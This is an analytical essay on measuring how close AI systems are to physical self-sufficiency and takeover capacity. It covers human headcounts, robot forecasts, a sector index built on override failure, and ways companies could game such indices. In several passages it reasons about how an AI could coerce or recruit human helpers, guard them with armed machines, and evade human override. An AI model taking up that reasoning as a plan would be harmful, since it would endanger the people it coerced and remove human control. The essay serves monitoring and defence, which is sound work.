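Unlike a yes-or-no milestone, a headcount can show progress years in advance. If the headcount were 30 million today, it would have to fall by about 64% a year to reach 1,000 in ten years. Two surveys a few years apart could show whether it was falling anywhere near that fast.

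The researchers would have to decide how large an AI population to consider, for how long, and what kind of people to count. Chip factories employ specialists whom nobody could quickly replace. Other jobs might need only unskilled workers, whom Cotra imagines an AI directing through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. The journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he doesn't think a thousand people would be enough, because the jobs are too scattered. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, even if robots do 99% of the work there. Lee's first guess was also tens of millions, though he wasn't sure.

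The fewer people an AI needs, the more easily it can find them. Cotra thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible. In a world of about 8 billion people, an AI that needed 30 million helpers would have to win over about one person in 270, while one that needed 8,000 would have to win over one in a million. The helpers would also have to be in the right places and able to learn the work, and other people might try to stop them.

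*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from an AI safety funder, describes people who came to believe that an AI was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. Keeping a chip factory running is a very different task, but these cases show that some people would help an AI without threats or payment.

The note also credits Cotra with arguing that no AI takeover could last without self-sufficiency, which is a stronger claim than she made in January. She argued that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, since otherwise they would destroy themselves too. But she thought they could plausibly take over and keep robust control while people still did key physical jobs. Her caveat seems right, because human rulers have always depended on other people's work. The decisive threshold could therefore come while AI still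 needs a great many people.

An AI in that position would need enough willing or coerced workers:

W + kG ≥ N

where N is the number of people it needs, W is the number who would work for it willingly, G is the number of armed machines it has for guarding the rest, and k is the number of workers each machine can guard. Suppose nobody is willing and each machine can guard 50 people, which is an invented ratio. To control 30 million workers, the AI would need 600,000 armed machines. If automation reduced the number of workers it needed to a million, it would need only 20,000. Better robots and more weapons can therefore both bring the threshold closer. But this is a condition for keeping power after a victory. The AI would still have to defeat armies first, and workers under guard can work slowly or sabotage the equipment.

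Self-sufficiency doesn't guarantee a takeover either, since a self-sufficient AI might do what people want. In January 2026, Cotra estimated a 2.5% chance that self-sufficient AI would exist by the end of the year. In another Planned Obsolescence post, she put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control at only 0.5%. She defined such a loss as AI operating outside anyone's control and able to withstand even a highly coordinated attack by the US military.

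### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

They disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the problem is mostly the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI models could make good use of robot bodies that factories already produce. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she expects AI to outperform the best human experts at every job that can be done remotely by the early 2030s. Such systems could use human labour to build robots for themselves. She thinks they could control enough machinery to make more chips and robots within a year or two, although she is very unsure how hard this would be.

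Lee puts more emphasis on the robots' physical limitations. Robots still lack the touch and precision of a human hand, and a prototype may need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades in a wide range of conditions. Once someone builds a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

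Cotra asked Lee whether they should simply extrapolate if production of a good enough robot doubled every year. If factories made 20,000 robots in 2025, which is near the top of the estimates for humanoids, and doubled production every year, their total output would reach 100 million during 2037. If production tripled every year, it would reach that total in 2033. With doubling, but with each robot lasting only a week, there would be 100 million in working order by about 2043, only six years later. Factories would then have to make 5 billion robots a year, though, and nobody would pay for that. Lee's point about repairs is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that the doubling would continue.

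They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that smarter systems could work out the rest by trial and error. They could both be right, because Lee's example involves a sudden loss, while Cotra expects the experts to be around during the automation. The danger to people would grow as AI learned this knowledge, so a survey of the supply chain should record which jobs only people know how to do.

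These arguments rest on different views of history. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change point out that the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, and that neither electricity nor computers visibly raised the rate. People who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years and argue that growth, which was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, has sped up greatly before and could do so again if machines replaced human labour entirely.

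Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what to watch, but they would interpret some of it differently.

| Sign | Cotra | Lee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot hands | Wants to track their improvement | Thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks |
| General-purpose robot models | Stagnation would lengthen her forecast | Will watch robots' abilities as they develop |
| Number of humanoids | Wants to track production | Rapid growth would suggest that he is wrong |
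| Cost and repairs | Less important than AI's abilities | Faster improvement would shorten his forecast |
| Specialised machines in chip factories and power stations | Counts as progress towards self-sufficiency | Expects it, with people still doing the last 1 to 5% |

Humanoid shipments are growing quickly, and Lee said that a rapid increase would count against him even if the robots weren't amazing. But he also wanted to see robots that could replace more and more of the workforce, and few of the new humanoids do productive work yet. Investors are betting on faster progress. Understanding AI's *19 robotics companies to watch* (2026) counts at least 621 robotics companies that raised a total of $31.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

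The evidence on reliability favours Lee. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), an article by one of his colleagues, reports that Unitree's G1 can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes to cool down, so it spends 40% to 67% of its time cooling down. Some Agility Robotics robots began to fall over after thousands of steps because a flexing circuit board disconnected a cable whenever they crouched. Human engineers found that fault, but a self-sufficient AI would have to find thousands like it on its own.

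The evidence on learning is more favorable to Cotra's view. In August 2026 Generalist announced a model that can complete a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon announced the same ability for tasks of up to ten minutes. Nearly every humanoid deployment today takes a lot of setup and training, according to Understanding AI. If the new results hold up outside the companies' own tests, deployments could need much less of both.

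Cotra's software forecasts have erred in both directions. She overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025 and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete about half of software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). But Denain and Rivière point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that companies can copy software almost for free, while factories have to build each robot. Her excessive caution about programming is therefore only weak evidence that she is too cautious about robots. Ten years looks optimistic for full self-sufficiency, but the number of people AI needs could fall sharply much sooner.

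### Lessons from measuring national power

Political scientists have tried for a long time to reduce a country's power to one number. The best-known attempt is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the Relative National Power project lists with GDP as the two most popular measures in quantitative research. CINC covers 1816 to 2022 and uses six resources: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. To calculate a country's score, researchers work out its share of the world total for each resource and average the six shares:

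CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A country with 12% of the world's soldiers and 6% of each of the other five resources would score 0.07.

One data-entry error can greatly distort an index. The Correlates of War project's data page, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, records that somebody once typed 15200 instead of 1004 for Russia's military personnel in 2000, which raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11. An index of AI's capacity would be even more vulnerable to errors because it would rely on much newer and patchier data than counts of soldiers.

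The index is also based on the assumption that a tonne of steel or a soldier adds the same amount to every country's capability. The project's codebook, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), concedes that this is sometimes questionable. It adds that the index wasn't meant to be the best predictor of success in war, and that there is growing evidence that capability and success differ. *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (Tellis, 2000) observes that some aggregate indicators classified the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers. The Soviet Union later broke up, and Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War within weeks.

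The political scientist Michael Beckley criticises CINC and GDP for measuring gross resources, without subtracting what a country has to spend on itself. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* explains that he prefers to measure net resources by multiplying total GDP by GDP per person. Suppose one country has a billion people and a GDP of $5 trillion, while another has 100 million people and a GDP of $4 trillion. The smaller country scores more than six times as high on Beckley's measure, because its GDP per person is $40,000, compared with $5,000 in the larger one.

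His criticism also applies to AI. If an AI controlled 100,000 robots but needed 70,000 of them to run its mines, power stations and repair shops, it would have only 30,000 left to use against people. Another AI with 50,000 robots and human workers to maintain everything could use all 50,000, for as long as the workers cooperated. A gross count would rank the first AI higher, even though the second could use more robots in a short conflict.

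### An index for one sector

The obvious way to build an index for AI is to combine the four quantities that determine how dangerous a group of machines is. For one sector, it could be

I = m × a × c × f

where m is the share of the work that machines do, a is the share of that machine work that AI controls, c is the share of the AI-controlled work under common command, and f is the chance that people fail to override the AI.

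Suppose machines do 60% of a sector's work, AI controls half of that, 40% of the AI-controlled work is under common command, and overriding the AI fails one time in ten. These are invented numbers, since nobody has measured all four for any sector. The index is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012

Now suppose the company dismisses the staff who know how to run the equipment by hand, and attempts to override the AI then fail half the time. The index rises fivefold, to 0.06, even though the company has added no robots.

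Multiplying the four numbers suits this purpose better than averaging them, the method CINC uses. The average would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5. If AI controlled none of the machines, the average would still be 0.275, while the product would correctly be zero.

The formula works only if each share is a share of the previous one. Statisticians might instead find that AI controls 50% of all machine work and that 40% of all machine work is under common command. The systems that could defect together would then do anywhere from none of the sector's work, if the two groups don't overlap, to 24% of it, if AI controls everything under common command, compared with 12% in the example.

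The four quantities also affect one another. If a supplier doubled its share of the AI-controlled work from 40% to 80%, a defection could overwhelm the staff who would have to override it. If the chance of failure rose from 0.1 to 0.5 as a result, the index would rise tenfold, to 0.12, whereas it would only double if the supplier's share alone changed.

Small uncertainties also multiply. Suppose researchers can only narrow m to between 0.5 and 0.7, a to between 0.3 and 0.7, c to between 0.2 and 0.6, and f to between 0.05 and 0.3. The index could then be as low as 0.0015 or almost 60 times higher, at 0.088, so its second digit is too uncertain to base a decision on.

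Finally, the index doesn't show how large the worst case is. A score of 0.012 could mean a 10% chance of losing 12% of the sector or the certainty of losing 1.2%. Most countries could cope with losing 1.2% of their electricity, but losing 12% might cause blackouts. The index should therefore report a separate total for the first three numbers, which shows how much of the sector could defect together, alongside the chance of override failing.

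### Averages, minimums and maximums

A decisive threshold would involve several sectors, so finding it would require combining their scores. Here are invented scores from 0 to 100 for three countries, where a higher score means AI has more capacity that people couldn't take back.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 30 | 5 | 60 |
| Transport | 30 | 10 | 60 |
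| Weapons | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| Repair and manufacturing | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| Lowest sector | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Highest sector | 30 | 80 | 60 |

Each method puts a different country at the top. Country C has the highest average, Country A has the highest minimum and Country B has the highest maximum.

The lowest score is the best guide to whether AI could survive alone, because AI would need every sector to do so. In Country C, AI couldn't repair anything, so the power stations would eventually stop. The highest score is a better guide to whether AI could harm or coerce people, because control of one sector may be enough. In Country B, AI could use its weapons to force people to do the repairs. The average is a poor guide to either, although a rise in it would show that AI was spreading.

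The average also depends on how statisticians divide the economy. If they split transport into ports, roads and railways, and Country C scored 60 in each, its average would rise from 35 to about 43. The minimum and maximum wouldn't change.

The choice of weights can also change the ranking. If weapons counted for half the total and the other three sectors shared the rest equally, Country B would move from last place to first, with a score of about 43, and Countries A and C would tie at 30. Nobody knows the right weights, because AI has never fought a war against people and there are no past results to fit them to. But if a country's score rises in one sector and falls in none, its total can't fall under any weights. Statisticians could publish comparisons of that kind with confidence and admit that the rest depend on judgement.

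### Gaming the target

If a government restricted companies whose index rose above 0.05, some of them would look for easy ways to lower it without reducing the AI's real capacity. A company could pay someone to click "approve" on every action, so that AI-controlled work was counted as AI-assisted. It could also give two names to the same model, or hold its drills on quiet Sundays.

A measure can also stop tracking the outcome even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks. Hundreds of experts helped build it, and AI models matched the experts' performance soon after its release, but the effects on the economy remained muted. An index of physical capacity could fail in the same way if, for example, the share of robots under AI control rose quickly because companies were buying humanoid robots that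 dance.

Governments can make assessments harder to game by relying on surprise drills and planted errors rather than paperwork. These tests would cost more than a questionnaire, so it makes sense to start with the sites where a failure would do the most damage.

### Capacity that isn't in the machines

The index counts only machines, so an AI that controlled none would score zero even if 10,000 people were ready to do what it asked. It might also pay people who didn't know they were working for an AI. The headcount partly fixes this omission by showing how many helpers would be enough, but someone would also have to estimate how many people an AI could recruit.

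A small amount of capacity could also matter far more than its share of any sector would suggest. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* suggests that an AI able to run biology laboratories by itself, or to carry out targeted attacks on world leaders, might already be catastrophically dangerous. A few laboratories would barely change a national average, so a government should list such facilities individually rather than include them in an index.

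### Why nobody runs the removal test

No government will send all electricity workers home to see what the machines do without them. Temporarily removing AI is much easier, but even that has gone badly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 57 experienced software developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

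Many developers didn't want to work without AI. More of them refused to take part than in METR's earlier study, partly because the pay was a third of the earlier rate. Between 30 and 50% of those METR surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The study therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most.

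Among developers who had been in the earlier study, AI reduced the time per task by 18%, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to give up AI even for one afternoon's paid work, so their employers may be just as unwilling to switch it off during a scare.

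Estimates of how much AI speeds people up can partly replace a removal test. If AI makes people u times as fast, and they would return to their old speed without it, taking it away reduces output by

L = 1 − 1/u

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast of when AI will automate coding, cites speedups ranging from 1.04 times, based on METR's study, to 4 times, from an internal survey at Anthropic. Losing the AI would therefore reduce output by between 4% and 75%, or by more if people's skills had faded.

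Strikes and bad weather that keep workers away could provide some evidence of how well machines run without people. If dockers at an automated port walked out and it still moved 5% of its usual containers, its machines might be close to adequacy. Researchers would have to find out how many managers and engineers had stayed at work, and the test would last only until something important broke. Factories that run unstaffed at night could report how many hours they go before someone has to come in. Such records would fall far short of a test that removed everyone, but they could show whether the machines were running longer without people each year.

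### When a dashboard is better

A dashboard would publish each measurement separately and leave out the total. This is the better choice when the parts call for different responses. In the earlier example, the sector scored 0.012. Another sector, with invented values of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, would have exactly the same score:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.012

But in the second sector, overriding the AI fails 80% of the time, so officials should improve the controls and train staff. In the first, overriding usually works, so splitting the AI-controlled machines among unrelated suppliers might be more useful. Officials who looked only at the index would have no reason to treat the two sectors differently.

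A dashboard is also better while the data are poor, because readers can see which measurements are missing. To calculate an index, someone has to fill each gap with a guess, and readers may then forget that the guess is there.

An index is useful for following one sector over time, as long as the definitions stay the same. A port authority could compare this year's score with last year's even if it wasn't sure what either score meant in absolute terms. An index could also help a government decide which of 500 sites to inspect first. It would probably choose some sites wrongly, but the inspections would correct those mistakes and little would be lost.

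A government could use a dashboard with alarms to watch for the decisive threshold. One alarm might go off if AI under common command could push any essential service below the minimum the public needs, and people had failed to restore that service in the last drill. Another could go off if the number of people needed for AI production halved within two years. Neither alarm would depend on an average across sectors, so low scores in transport would not hide a dangerous score in weapons. The government would have to set the alarm limits without knowing where the threshold is. It should start with low limits and raise them only if repeated drills went well, because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary inspection, while a missed one might be impossible to correct.
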